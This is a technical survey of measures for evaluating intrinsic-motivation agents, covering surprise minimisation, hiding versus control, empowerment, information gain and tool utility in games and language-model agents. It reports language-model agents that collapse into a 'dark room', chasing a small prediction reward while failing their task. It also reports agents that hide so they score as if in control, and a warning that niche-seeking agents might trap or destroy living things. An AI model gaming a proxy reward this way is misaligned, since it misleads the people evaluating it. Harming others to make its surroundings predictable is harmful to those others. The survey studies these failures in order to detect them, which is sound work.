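The tests used two simple worlds. In a static maze, the agent trained only to minimise surprise stood still, while the one trained to maximise surprise learned to find the exit. In the other world, butterflies flew about at random and disappeared when caught. The surprise-minimiser caught them, because fewer moving objects meant fewer different scenes, and the surprise-maximiser avoided them. The adaptive agent, which chose between these two objectives, settled on seeking surprise in the maze and avoiding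 it on a large butterfly map, where it caught more than half of the butterflies without any reward for doing so.

On a small butterfly map, the adaptive agent did the opposite and avoided the butterflies. A random agent catches most of them there by bumping into them, so its entropy is already fairly low, and avoiding butterflies changes the entropy about as much as catching them does. The adaptive agent also avoided butterflies on the large map when Hugessen and colleagues filled it with them. At medium densities, it switched between catching and avoiding them. The task was the same throughout, and only the random agent's chance of catching butterflies had changed.

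Furutanpey and Dustdar repeated the comparison between single-direction agents on the small maps, with 15 runs each. In the maze, SMiRL reached the exit at best 1 percent of the time on average. In the butterfly world, it caught 2.7 butterflies per episode, against 2.3 for a random agent. RND caught 3.3 and also solved the maze, so a novelty-seeker does not always fail in the butterfly world. They did not test the adaptive agent.

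### What a difference from random proves

A difference larger than the variation between runs shows that the agent's way of acting changes the entropy, but not that the agent responds to what it sees. An agent that always stays put ignores its observations as completely as a random one, yet its entropy may be far lower. If its entropy is zero, its signal is 100 percent, the maximum for any reduction in a discrete world. Increases can exceed 100 percent, and in the maze wandering scored higher than standing still. But in an empty room of four cells, where a random agent spends equal time in each, no agent can raise the entropy further, so standing still would give the highest possible signal.

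High entropy raises a similar difficulty. An agent watching a noisy television scores zero if the random agent always faces the same screen, but if the random agent often turns to a blank wall, the first agent's higher entropy counts as control.

A small difference in entropy between an agent and a random one does not prove that the agent is incompetent, either. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, Hugessen and colleagues found that agents trained on the game's own score ended with about the same entropy as random agents. Playing well in those games does not make the screen noticeably more or less varied.

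The percentage also depends on the density model. Calculated from the entropies that Berseth and colleagues report, SMiRL's reduction is 70 percent in Tetris but only 31 percent in Assault, although the absolute difference is much larger in Assault. For continuous states, the percentage depends on the units as well. Changing them adds the same constant to both entropies, so the difference stays the same but the denominator changes and can even become zero.

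Another useful baseline is an idle agent, which shows how low entropy can be without any skill. In the maze it would have zero entropy, so the surprise-minimiser's low entropy there is no achievement. In Tetris an idle agent soon fills the board, so keeping entropy low does take skill. Furutanpey and Dustdar also simulated a policy that knows its own position but not where the butterflies are. It caught 2.45 butterflies per episode, compared with 3.47 for their information-seeking agent and 2.7 for SMiRL. This suggests that the information-seeking agent used what it saw of the butterflies, while SMiRL did only slightly better than the policy that couldn't see them.

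### Language-model agents in the dark room

Dark-room seeking also occurs in language-model agents, even when they have a task to complete. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Success earned 10 points. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode these small rewards add up to at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success. With models of three sizes, training still ended with perfect predictions, episodes that ran to the 50-step limit, and no successes.

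This happened because the training method, GRPO, scores each attempt at a task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 points for prediction. Their scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, which is as strong a training signal as a real difference in success would give. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller leaves these scores unchanged. Wang's software compares individual steps instead of whole attempts, but the scaling cancels in the same way. The agent drifts towards familiar situations that it can predict and fails more often, which produces more groups in which only the prediction reward differs between attempts.

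When Wang removed only the division, the mid-sized model succeeded in 52.9 percent of 140 test games, up from 0.7 percent. It succeeded in 57.9 percent without the prediction reward, so the reward brought no measurable benefit even when it did no harm. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run per condition. Neither further training nor removing the division restored an agent that had already collapsed.

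Wang also derived a warning rule from four collapsed runs. It raises an alarm when the entropy of the model's own output has fallen, prediction accuracy is at least 95 percent, and episodes last at least 95 percent of the permitted length. On three other runs that collapsed, the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 training steps before the collapse, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Entropy alone would have been a poor guide, because in one healthy run it fell to 0.04 shortly before the success rate jumped from 28 to 59 percent.

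## How can hiding be told apart from control?

An agent that hides from a changing world can have the same low observation entropy as one that has controlled that world. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to log what happens outside the agent's view. A simulator already stores that information, but a physical robot needs a separate camera or other sensor to record its surroundings.

Suppose a particle jumps at every step to a random one of the 16 cells in a room. Over a long run, the entropy of its position is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. An agent in a dark room next door has 0 bits of observation entropy, while the particle's entropy stays at 4 bits. An agent that watches the particle without interfering has 4 bits of observation entropy, and the particle's entropy also stays at 4 bits. A third agent stops the particle in a fifth cell, after it has spent one step in each of four others. In a 100-step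 episode, the particle then spends 96 steps in that fifth cell, so the particle's entropy and the agent's observation entropy are both only about 0.3 bits.

The hider scores slightly better on observation entropy than the agent that stopped the particle. Measuring the particle's own entropy corrects this ranking, but that entropy is 4 bits for both the hider and the watcher. Telling those two apart requires a record of how often the particle was in view.

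### The two-room experiment

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a world much like this example. It has an empty room and a busy room, where particles move about and bounce off the walls. The agent sees a small square around itself. It can move, wait, or tag a particle in view, which stops that particle permanently. The small version has 5 × 5 cells, a 3 × 3 view and two particles, and the large version has 15 × 15 cells, a 5 × 5 view and five particles. Episodes last 100 steps, and the learning agents receive no task reward.

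Rhinehart and colleagues logged the share of particles stopped, the share visible to the agent, and the state-visitation entropy of the particles' positions. They evaluated each method in 150 runs, 50 from each of three separately trained agents. These runs are plenty to describe how the trained agents behave, but three training runs provide much less evidence about how reliably a method produces that behaviour.

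Their own agents learned a model of the world and used it to maintain a belief, which gives a probability to each possible hidden state z. Let q be the current belief and q̄ the average of the beliefs held so far in the episode. The rewards were:

- Certainty, −H(q), which is high when the agent is sure of the present state.
- Niche creation, the average of log q̄(z) over the current belief. It is high when the present state is one that the agent has thought likely throughout the episode. This is SMiRL's objective applied to beliefs.
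- Information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the model's prediction a moment earlier. It concerns the present state, not the environment's rules.
- A combined reward, niche creation plus information gain.
- IC2, the method the paper proposes, which is −D(q‖q̄). It equals niche creation minus certainty.

To show what these rewards favour in principle, the table gives their long-run values in the particle example, in bits per step, for an agent with a perfect model. The hider knows that the particle exists but not where it is, so its belief is always spread evenly over the 16 cells.

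| Reward | Hides | Watches | Stops the particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Combined | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Only niche creation rewards stopping the particle more than both alternatives. The combined reward is the same for watching and stopping because this particle is as unpredictable as possible. If the particle could only step to one of two neighbouring cells, watching it would yield 1 bit of information per step, and the combined reward for watching would fall to −3. The tie under IC2 is more worrying because the hider earns the maximum reward. Its belief is equally vague at every step, so it matches its own average exactly.

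The trained agents' behaviour differed considerably from this ranking. In the results below, the SMiRL agent minimised the surprise of its raw observations, and the empowerment agent was rewarded for an estimate of its influence over future observations. The oracle is a scripted agent that reads the full state and goes to the nearest moving particle. The entropies are comparable only within a column.

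| Agent | Small: stopped | Small: visible | Small: entropy | Large: stopped | Large: visible | Large: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 98% | 91% | 0.13 | 89% | 46% | 1.02 |
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 0.22 | 58% | 46% | 3.13 |
| Combined | 92% | 94% | 0.33 | 67% | 50% | 2.83 |
| Random | 61% | 28% | 1.19 | 27% | 14% | 3.40 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% | 1.06 | 0% | 0% | 3.32 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 27% | 1.52 | 11% | 9% | 3.42 |
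| Certainty | 6% | 1% | 1.86 | 0% | 0% | 3.32 |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 1.95 | 26% | 23% | 3.58 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 46% | 1.95 | 0% | 0% | 3.32 |

The IC2 and combined agents took control in both worlds. In the small world the information-gain agent only watched, keeping particles in view more than half the time and stopping none. Rhinehart and colleagues describe SMiRL as the agent that hides in the dark room, and its low share of stopped particles supports this. But in the small world SMiRL saw particles about as often as the random agent did. The certainty agent hid much more clearly, with particles in view only 1 percent of the time.

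That is odd, because a certainty reward should make an agent look for the particles. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent has no incentive to find objects out of view if its learned model doesn't represent them, which may be what happened here. To reduce this risk, they trained a separate exploration policy to gather experience where the model was poor. The IC2 formula doesn't explain why its agents avoided the opposite failure, in which their beliefs remain vague, though a learned belief is unlikely to be as constant as the one in the example.

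In the small world, niche creation stopped half of the particles, but random actions stopped 61 percent, so the result is not evidence of partial control. In the large world, entropy alone would be misleading. Three agents saw nothing and stopped nothing, yet their particles had slightly lower entropy than the random agent's, even though the random agent stopped more than a quarter of its particles. With three trained agents per method, a difference that small may be due to chance.

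### Trapped boxes and averted eyes

A measure of control can also count the wrong behaviour as control. In a 3D room with one bouncing box, Rhinehart and colleagues counted the box as captured if the agent froze it or trapped it near a wall. The box was captured 84 percent of the time with the combined agent and 73 percent with the IC2 agent. But the combined agent tended to pin the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced between the wall and the agent at every step.

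The entropy of the box's position shows the difference. It was −0.96 for the IC2 agent and −0.06 for the combined agent, which is close to the random agent's 0.12. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.) Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the combined agent let the box move somewhat because watching it provided information gain. They add that some of this agent's training runs went badly, which also raised the entropy.

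An agent can hide while staying in one place. In an arena from the game Doom, where the agent can only turn and shoot, the niche-creation agent tended to shoot the monsters it saw at the start. It then turned back and forth over the area it had cleared, keeping the other monsters out of view. It killed 10 monsters per episode, compared with 14 for the random agent and 28 for IC2. An oracle trained on the game's own reward also killed 28, yet the average number of monsters in view was similar for the oracle (0.80) and the niche-creation agent (0.75). A low visibility score can therefore mean either that the agent has dealt with a threat or that it is facing away from it.

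### When shelter is competence

The two-room measures assume that the designer wants the particles stopped, but in the haunted-house task that Berseth and colleagues built for SMiRL, the designer wants the agent to escape. Enemies pursue it from the left side of a map, and the right side has a safe room that they can't enter. An agent that reaches this room has succeeded, but it would score poorly on the share of enemies stopped because the enemies outside still move as freely as before.

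The agent has to find doors that appear in different places in every episode, so searching is more surprising than staying among the enemies. It can still reduce total surprise over a long enough episode. Suppose that each step among the enemies brings 3 bits of surprise, each step of a ten-step search brings 5, and each step in the safe room brings 0.5. Over an episode of 500 steps, staying outside brings a total of 1,500 bits, while searching and then sheltering brings 295. Searching gives the lower total in any episode longer than 18 steps.

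Berseth and colleagues found this pattern in their trained agent, whose surprise was much lower late in the episode than early on. But SMiRL found the safe room only when given an added bonus for visiting rarely seen locations, because an agent cannot learn that the room is calm without having been there.

Finding the doors wherever they are, more often than a random agent does, is better evidence of skill than early surprise, which an agent may also show if it wanders across a map into a cupboard. Taking shelter counts as competence if reaching the shelter takes that kind of skill and the task requires only the agent's own safety. A designer also may not want an agent to control everything around it. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots trained with their niche-based rewards might learn to trap or disable one another, and that an agent trained this way might trap or destroy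 living things to make them predictable.

### Empowerment

The measures so far require someone to decide what counts as control in each environment. Empowerment is a general alternative that measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, the term engineers use for the most information a communication line can carry:

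empowerment = max I(A; X′)

Here A is the action, X′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions. The mutual information I(A; X′) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next observation, measured in bits. If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. In a grid maze where an agent can move in four directions or stay, an open cell gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying, which leaves log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. A sealed cell gives zero bits.

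Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, points out that the mutual information can be written as

I(A; X′) = H(X′) − H(X′ | A),

the variety of the observations minus the variety that the actions do not determine. In front of a noisy television whose picture ignores the agent, the two terms are equal and cancel. Empowerment therefore ignores the static that inflates observation entropy.

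But this is a measure of what the agent could do. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains, the maximisation is a way of scoring a state, not a model of how anyone will act in it. An idle agent in an open maze cell has 2.3 bits of empowerment however long it stands there. To diagnose behaviour, Matusch and colleagues used realised empowerment, the influence actually shown in the log:

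I(X′; A | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, X′)

The first term measures how varied the agent's actions are when it observes X. The second measures how much uncertainty about the action remains once the next observation is known.

In the four example logs, the idle, looping and noise-watching agents each use a single action throughout, so all three have 0 bits of realised empowerment. The exploring agent moves right once and left once from each of cells 2 to 7, and it stays once and moves left once at cell 8. In these 14 of its 15 steps, the choice of action carries 1 bit of information, and the action can be identified from the next cell. The remaining step, a move right from cell 1, adds nothing because the agent takes no other action there. The average is 14/15 of a bit per step, which makes this the only measure so far that scores the exploring agent higher than the other three agents.

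### How far to trust a logged influence

The explorer scores well partly because it came back. If it had walked once along a corridor of 16 cells, it would have used one action in each and scored zero. Any agent that always responds the same way to the same observation also scores zero, however skilled it is. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate this with a simulated maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. An agent that likes cheese always checks a cue for the cheese's location, then goes there. Its preferences leave it only one route, so its "actual empowerment" is zero.

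Short logs can also make actions appear to have influence they don't have. If an agent sees the same screen twice, presses a different button each time, and a different random image follows, the formula gives 1 bit of influence per step even if the buttons do nothing. Longer logs don't remove every false result. If a robot's internal clock makes it press a disconnected button just before a bell rings on the hour, the press will appear to influence the bell, because the time of day determines both. Salge and colleagues therefore accept estimates from recorded data only if such common causes can be ruled out, and they define empowerment by what happens when someone intervenes on the actions.

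In the Atari and Minecraft logs that Matusch and colleagues analysed, idle agents had zero realised empowerment in all four games. Among active agents, realised empowerment was a poor guide to skill. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment, 0.40 nats, because almost any action moves the paddle. In Montezuma's Revenge, a curious agent that earned essentially no reward had the highest empowerment, while the best player had 0.14 nats and the random agent 0.13. Across all agents and games, empowerment had a correlation of 0.41 with task reward, compared with 0.54 for observation entropy.

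Minecraft looks like a success because the random agent had the highest observation entropy there but the lowest realised empowerment of any active agent, at 0.08 nats. That low value may be partly an artefact of the agent seeing so many new frames, since a frame that appears only once can't be paired with two different actions and so contributes zero.

Lidayan and colleagues used a version of empowerment that depends less on which actions the agent chose. From each Crafter player's log, they estimated what every action does in every situation, treated untried actions as having random results, and calculated the full channel capacity. They left out ordinary movement and added up the results over all situations. This "experienced empowerment" rose steadily throughout play, even after entropy had levelled off, and correlated with achievements in the game in both adults and children. Because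 it is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of situations a player has met, so some of the correlation may reflect how much of the game each player saw.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for estimating empowerment from many turns of text. The estimates correlated strongly with average task performance in text games and in web and tool-use environments.

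### Influence that the agent cannot see

Empowerment is least suited to detecting shelter-hiding. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that an agent's influence counts only as far as the agent can observe it. But observable influence counts even if it is trivial. The exploring agent would still score 14/15 of a bit if its corridor were inside a sealed bunker, whatever was happening outside. In the large two-room world, the agent trained to maximise empowerment neither saw nor stopped any particles.

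Hidden states can also make empowerment understate real control. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, but hidden wiring swaps them half of the time. An agent that can't tell when they are swapped finds the lamp on half the time whichever button it presses, so its empowerment is zero. If it can tell, its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment never falls when the agent can distinguish more of the states that affect its actions. Wilson and colleagues found the same effect in the maze with the cheese, where reading the cue raised the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.6 bits. Entering either arm trapped the agent there and reduced its empowerment to zero, whether it had found the cheese or the shock.

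An evaluator who has logged the outside world can apply the realised formula to that log, using the particle's position instead of the agent's observation. With enough data, an agent pacing in a bunker then scores close to zero, as it should. But an agent that stops the particle early in the episode and then rests also scores close to zero, because its influence shows in only one step out of a hundred. This agent's control is visible in the particle's entropy, which has fallen from 4 bits to 0.3.

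## How much does the agent learn for what it spends?

Information gain measures how far an observation changes an agent's beliefs. An agent pacing in a sealed bunker may control everything it sees next, but once it knows the bunker it gains nothing. If p is the agent's belief before an observation and q its belief afterwards, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log₂ (q(h)/p(h)),

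where the sum runs over the hypotheses h that the agent considers. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a lever opens a door or does nothing. It pulls the lever and the door opens. Its belief in the first hypothesis rises from ½ to 1, and the gain is 1 bit. A second pull brings 0 bits.

Information gain equals the reduction in uncertainty when averaged over everything the agent thinks it might observe, but the two can differ for a single observation. Suppose the lever sometimes sticks, and an agent that is 90 percent sure it works sees the door stay shut. If its confidence drops to 50 percent, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises from 0.47 bits to 1. Its information gain, measured as the divergence, is still 0.74 bits because its belief changed.

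### Rules and states

The hypotheses can concern the environment's rules or its present state. An agent that watches a particle jump at random among 16 cells keeps gaining 4 bits of information about the state at each step, but it soon learns that the jumps are random and then has little more to learn about the rules.

An agent may steadily gain information about the state because it is monitoring something useful or because it is observing something unpredictable. Static on a screen provides a large gain if the image counts as part of the state. Information gain about the rules can continue only while the agent has something left to learn, so it is the better test for wasted time.

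### Counting transitions

Matusch and colleagues estimated the information gain about the rules from a table of transitions, each made up of an observation, the action taken there and the next observation. For each pair of observation and action, the table holds a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about unknown probabilities with counts. Every possible next observation starts with a count of 1, and each occurrence in the log adds 1. The information gain is the total entropy of these beliefs at the start minus their total entropy at the end.

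With raw counts, this estimator can rank repetition above exploration. Suppose any action in the four example logs could lead to any of eight observations. The idle agent's fifteen repeats of one transition then score 6.5 nats, while the exploring agent's fifteen different transitions score only 5.4. The calculation is correct. The idle agent has become very sure that staying at D leads to none of the other seven observations, and ruling out each one adds to its score. In the Atari and Minecraft logs, the raw-count version correlated at −0.44 with task reward.

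Matusch and colleagues therefore counted each different transition once, however often it occurred. They reasoned that their games were nearly deterministic, with over 80 percent of pairs leading to a single next image, so seeing a transition once is almost enough to learn what follows a pair. This change cuts the idle agent's gain to 0.36 nats and leaves the exploring agent's at 5.4. In the game logs, it raised the correlation with task reward to 0.49.

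The corrected measure of information gain behaved much like observation entropy. Their correlation was 0.95, and the same agent ranked first on both in every game. But they differed for the idle agent in Minecraft, which had more than half the random agent's entropy and less than 1 percent of its information gain. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of different images, while this estimate of information gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of different transitions, so it distinguishes more clearly between low and high variety.

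Lidayan and colleagues used a simpler estimate. They gave each state-action pair a score of log(1 + N), where N is the number of times the player has tried it. The gain in an episode is the increase in total score divided by the number of steps. With base-2 logarithms, the first try of a pair adds 1, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42. If each example log is treated as one episode, the idle agent averages 0.27 per step, the looping agent 0.60, and the exploring and noise-watching agents 1 each.

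Neither method detects noise. Each new image gets its own row in the table, and nothing the agent learned from one random image carries over to the next. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest information gain as well as the highest entropy. Matusch and colleagues suspect that its gain would fall if the images were grouped by meaning.

### Disagreement among models

An ensemble of models can recognise noise, because each model generalises from one image to another. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five neural networks to predict what the agent would observe next. The networks started from different random settings and learned from different samples of the agent's experience. The variance of their predictions was the estimate of how much the agent still had to learn.

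Suppose a lamp's brightness is either 0 or 100, with equal probability. A network that minimises its squared error learns to predict the average, 50. With enough data, all five networks predict 50, so their disagreement is close to zero, although each prediction is still wrong by 50.

Pathak and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After many transitions, prediction error was still higher for the 1s, but disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both. In a 3D maze, agents rewarded for disagreement did about as well as agents rewarded for prediction error, and better once the maze contained a noisy television.

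The method works only after the networks have trained on enough of the noise. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without a task reward, also states that the agent must first explore the noisy area thoroughly. Fifteen pictures out of a million would probably not be enough. Disagreement is also measured as a variance rather than in bits, and five networks can make the same wrong prediction if they share a blind spot.

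### Dividing by the cost

Information gain per unit cost is the gain divided by the steps, energy, tokens or money the agent used to get it. For the four example logs, the number of new transitions is a crude measure of gain.

| Agent | New transitions | Energy | New transitions per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Looping | 4 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Noise-watching | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
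| Exploring | 15 | 14.1 | 1.06 |

The noise-watching agent scores highest by a wide margin because every picture counts as new. The idle agent scores higher than the looping agent, which found four times as many transitions, because staying in place counts as 0.1 units of spending and moving counts as 1. An agent that stayed in place for one step and then switched itself off would score higher still, at 1/0.1 = 10.

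The error about noise goes away if the model can learn that the screen is random. Suppose the model starts with two hypotheses, that the picture is fixed and that it changes at random. The first change rules out a fixed picture, and later pictures add nothing. If this discovery counts as one new fact instead of fifteen new transitions, the noise-watching agent's ratio drops from 10 to 0.67, which puts the exploring agent first, and the ratio keeps dropping the longer the agent watches.

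Better modelling doesn't correct the idle agent's score, because its gain was already right and the problem is the small denominator. Dividing by steps instead of energy would rank it last, at 1/15, or about 0.07. But the ranking would then depend on which resource the evaluator chose to count, and an agent that stops after one step would still score 1, the same as the explorer.

Subtracting the resources an agent uses from the amount it learns avoids rewarding it merely for using almost nothing. *ToolGate* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that also process images, treating a tool call as worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the resources the call uses. In the example logs, if each unit of energy counts as half a transition, the exploring agent scores 7.95, the idle agent 0.25 and the looping agent −3.5. Somebody has to choose that weight, however,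 and above about 1.1 transitions per unit the idle agent scores higher than the explorer. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a similar scheme to train assistants that ask users for missing details, rewarding each question for the information it elicits and penalising questions that make no progress.

Whatever the formula, the log should record the amount learned and the resources used separately. One new transition in fifteen steps is a clear warning, but a reader can't see it from a ratio of 0.67 alone.

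### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues tested whether information gain correlates with successful exploration in people. They analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who played Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a short video about the controls but were given no goal and saw no score. The researchers also trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, for a million steps each. One kind earned rewards for novelty, another for entropy, and the third for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements, such as placing a crafting table. Agents that acted at random provided a baseline.

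The main measure of success was the share of achievements a player unlocked, both per episode and over all episodes. Other scores measured how broadly and deeply the player had progressed through the achievements, some of which require earlier ones, and how much of the map they had visited.

Information gain, unlike entropy and empowerment, showed no consistent relationship with the players' achievement scores. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this is because a player can gain a lot of information by trying many actions in every situation, even though most have no effect. Their formula makes this easy because log(1 + N) depends on how often the player has tried an action, not on what happened next. A player who presses every button in front of a tree gets full credit for each first attempt, even if only one button cuts wood.

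Other results from the study fit this explanation. Children matched adults on information gain but scored lower on every measure of exploration except breadth. The novelty-seeking agents gained more information than the agents trained on achievements, but scored lower on most of the exploration measures.

The way the study averaged information gain may also have weakened the relationship. It computed entropy and empowerment over a player's whole experience, but averaged information gain per step over episodes. A player who keeps going after the easy discoveries have run out lowers that average, even while unlocking difficult achievements. The humans' gain per episode declined over time, though it stayed above the agents'. Matusch and colleagues instead added up the gain over each agent's lifetime and found that it rose with task reward. The Crafter result is therefore stronger evidence against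 this estimate than against information gain in general. The Crafter sample was also small, and Lidayan and colleagues warn that all three measures depend on how they described the game's states.

### Bits per question

Recent studies of language-model agents mostly measure information gained about a hidden fact, such as the answer to a question, rather than about an environment's rules. The calculation is simplest when the researcher can list every possible answer. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had models identify one of 40 cities by asking up to 30 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, a second model removed the cities that the answer ruled out. If N cities remained before a question and M after it, the gain was log₂(N/M) bits. Identifying the city requires a total gain of log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits.

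Total gain predicted success poorly. The table shows three results from games in which the questioner could see only the conversation, not the list of remaining cities.

| Questioner | Games won | Questions | Bits per question | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |

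Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B obtained 93 percent of the information it needed and still lost 92 percent of its games. A second model kept track of the remaining cities, so the 93 percent measures what the answers implied, not what Qwen3-8B worked out from them. The information gained per question and the number of questions were clearer signs of the failure.

Open-ended questions show a similar pattern. *GuessingGame* (2025) found that higher information gain per question went with shorter games and greater accuracy for every model and setting it tested. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) also recorded the share of redundant questions. Its agents did better in Battleship and Guess Who? when the model proposed several questions and a program chose the one with the highest expected information gain, so the model's first question was often not its most informative.

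Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, estimated information gain from the answers alone. A questioner saw between 4 and 1,024 paragraphs and had to find the target with exactly log₂ N questions, the fewest that can guarantee finding it. The same model answered yes or no, seeing only the target paragraph. The entropy of the answers is highest, at 1 bit, when half of them are yes.

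Across six models, the entropy of the answers to the opening questions correlated at 0.88 with the share of games won. Kimi K3 received a yes 49 percent of the time, which is almost one bit per question, and won 82 percent of its games. Claude Opus 5 received a yes 22 percent of the time, or 0.76 bits per question, and won 41 percent. With only six models, the correlation is suggestive at best, and Potash points out an exception: Grok 4.6 won more often than GLM-5.3 although its questions yielded less information. Cost had almost no correlation with performance (−0.05), and the cost per win ranged from $0.36 to $2.46.

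This estimate is the entropy of the answers, which equals the information gain only if the answers are correct. Potash checked 34 wrong answers from Opus 5 on which three judging models agreed, and in 32 of them Opus 5 had said "no" to something stated in the paragraph's first sentence. Opus 5's low share of yes answers was therefore partly caused by wrong answers. An answerer that tossed a coin would raise the estimate to its maximum of 1 bit per question while the questioner learned nothing, as in the noisy-TV problem.

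### Gain from searching and reading

When nobody can list the possible answers, a researcher who knows the correct one can measure how much more probable it becomes. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, did this for a small model that answered questions by reading documents one at a time. The gain from a document is

log p(correct answer | documents read so far) − log p(correct answer | documents read before this one),

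where a frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. This is the logarithm in the divergence formula for a single hypothesis, the true one. It can be negative, which happens when a document makes the correct answer look less likely.

Successful runs gained an average of 4.06 nats in total, and unsuccessful runs gained 2.10. Reading therefore made the correct answer about 58 times more probable in a typical successful run and about 8 times more probable in a typical unsuccessful one. Easier questions might produce both larger gains and more correct answers, so the difference does not prove that better reading caused the success.

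Dou also used the gain as a training reward. With a reward only for the final answer, the model improved at first, then collapsed until every output broke the required format. All attempts then received the same penalty, which left no differences in reward for the model to learn from. Adding the reward for gain prevented the collapse. In Wang's dark-room experiment, by contrast, differences in a small extra reward caused a collapse. The effect presumably depends on whether the extra reward favours progress on the task. Dou tested one small model with two attempts per question, so the result may not hold more widely.

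Other versions of the measure differ in their baseline. Wang et al., in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, take the probabilities from the model being trained, so the measure shifts as the model learns. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the documents a search found with uninformative ones, and divides by the length of the answer so that long and short answers are comparable. The paper calls the result information gain but notes that it is not information gain in Shannon's sense.

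An average gain per search can hide the point at which searching stops being useful. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) varied the number of searches its agent could make on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The agent answered 11.0 percent of the questions correctly with one search, 41.4 percent with two and 42.6 percent with four. Eight searches brought no further improvement.

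### Marginal tool utility

Information can be new to an agent and still be useless for its task. Marginal tool utility, which Iskandar and Gamez (2026) introduce in *Eta Given Delta*, scores a tool call by its effect on the chance of success:

Δᵢ = P(success | calls 1 to i) − P(success | calls 1 to i − 1)

A call that returns pages of irrelevant discussion may provide many bits of information, but its Δ is zero, or negative if it misleads the agent. Δ can also be high when the agent learns nothing, for example when a call applies the right correction to a program.

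A single log is not enough to estimate these probabilities because, as *ToolGate* points out, a run shows what happened with the call or without it, but not both. Researchers could restart the agent many times from just before and just after each call, but that takes a lot of compute. Iskandar and Gamez instead asked another language model to read the log up to each of those points and judge whether the call had raised the chance of success. They define tool efficiency as the share of calls that did.

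Iskandar and Gamez tested the measure on 25 tasks in which agents repaired faulty software. The agents could consult error logs, the developers' chat and a ticket tracker. The judge rated most calls to the error logs as useful and most calls to the other two as not useful. Iskandar and Gamez then removed tools to see whether the results agreed with the judge's ratings.

| Agent | Tools available | Tasks solved | Useful calls | All calls | Mean tool efficiency |
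|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | All three | 8 | 82 | 204 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Error logs only | 9 | 58 | 87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None of the three | 6 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All three | 9 | 32 | 104 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Error logs only | 9 | 23 | 43 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None of the three | 5 | – | – | – |

Removing the chat and the tickets did not reduce the number of tasks the agents solved, but when the error logs were removed as well, each agent solved three or four fewer. This supports the judge's ratings, though differences of three or four tasks in 25 are small. The ratings of individual calls are less certain. The judge rated 30 of GPT-5.3-Codex's chat and ticket calls as useful, yet the agent solved one more task without those tools. Either the judge rated too many calls as useful or the agent could find the same information elsewhere.

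Counting only whether each call helped also ignores how much it helped. Suppose one call raises the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent and three others to the same tool change nothing. The total gain is 80 percentage points, but Iskandar and Gamez's method counts one useful call against three useless ones and labels the tool not useful. Credit also depends on the order of calls. If two tools return the same error message, the one the agent calls first gets the credit.

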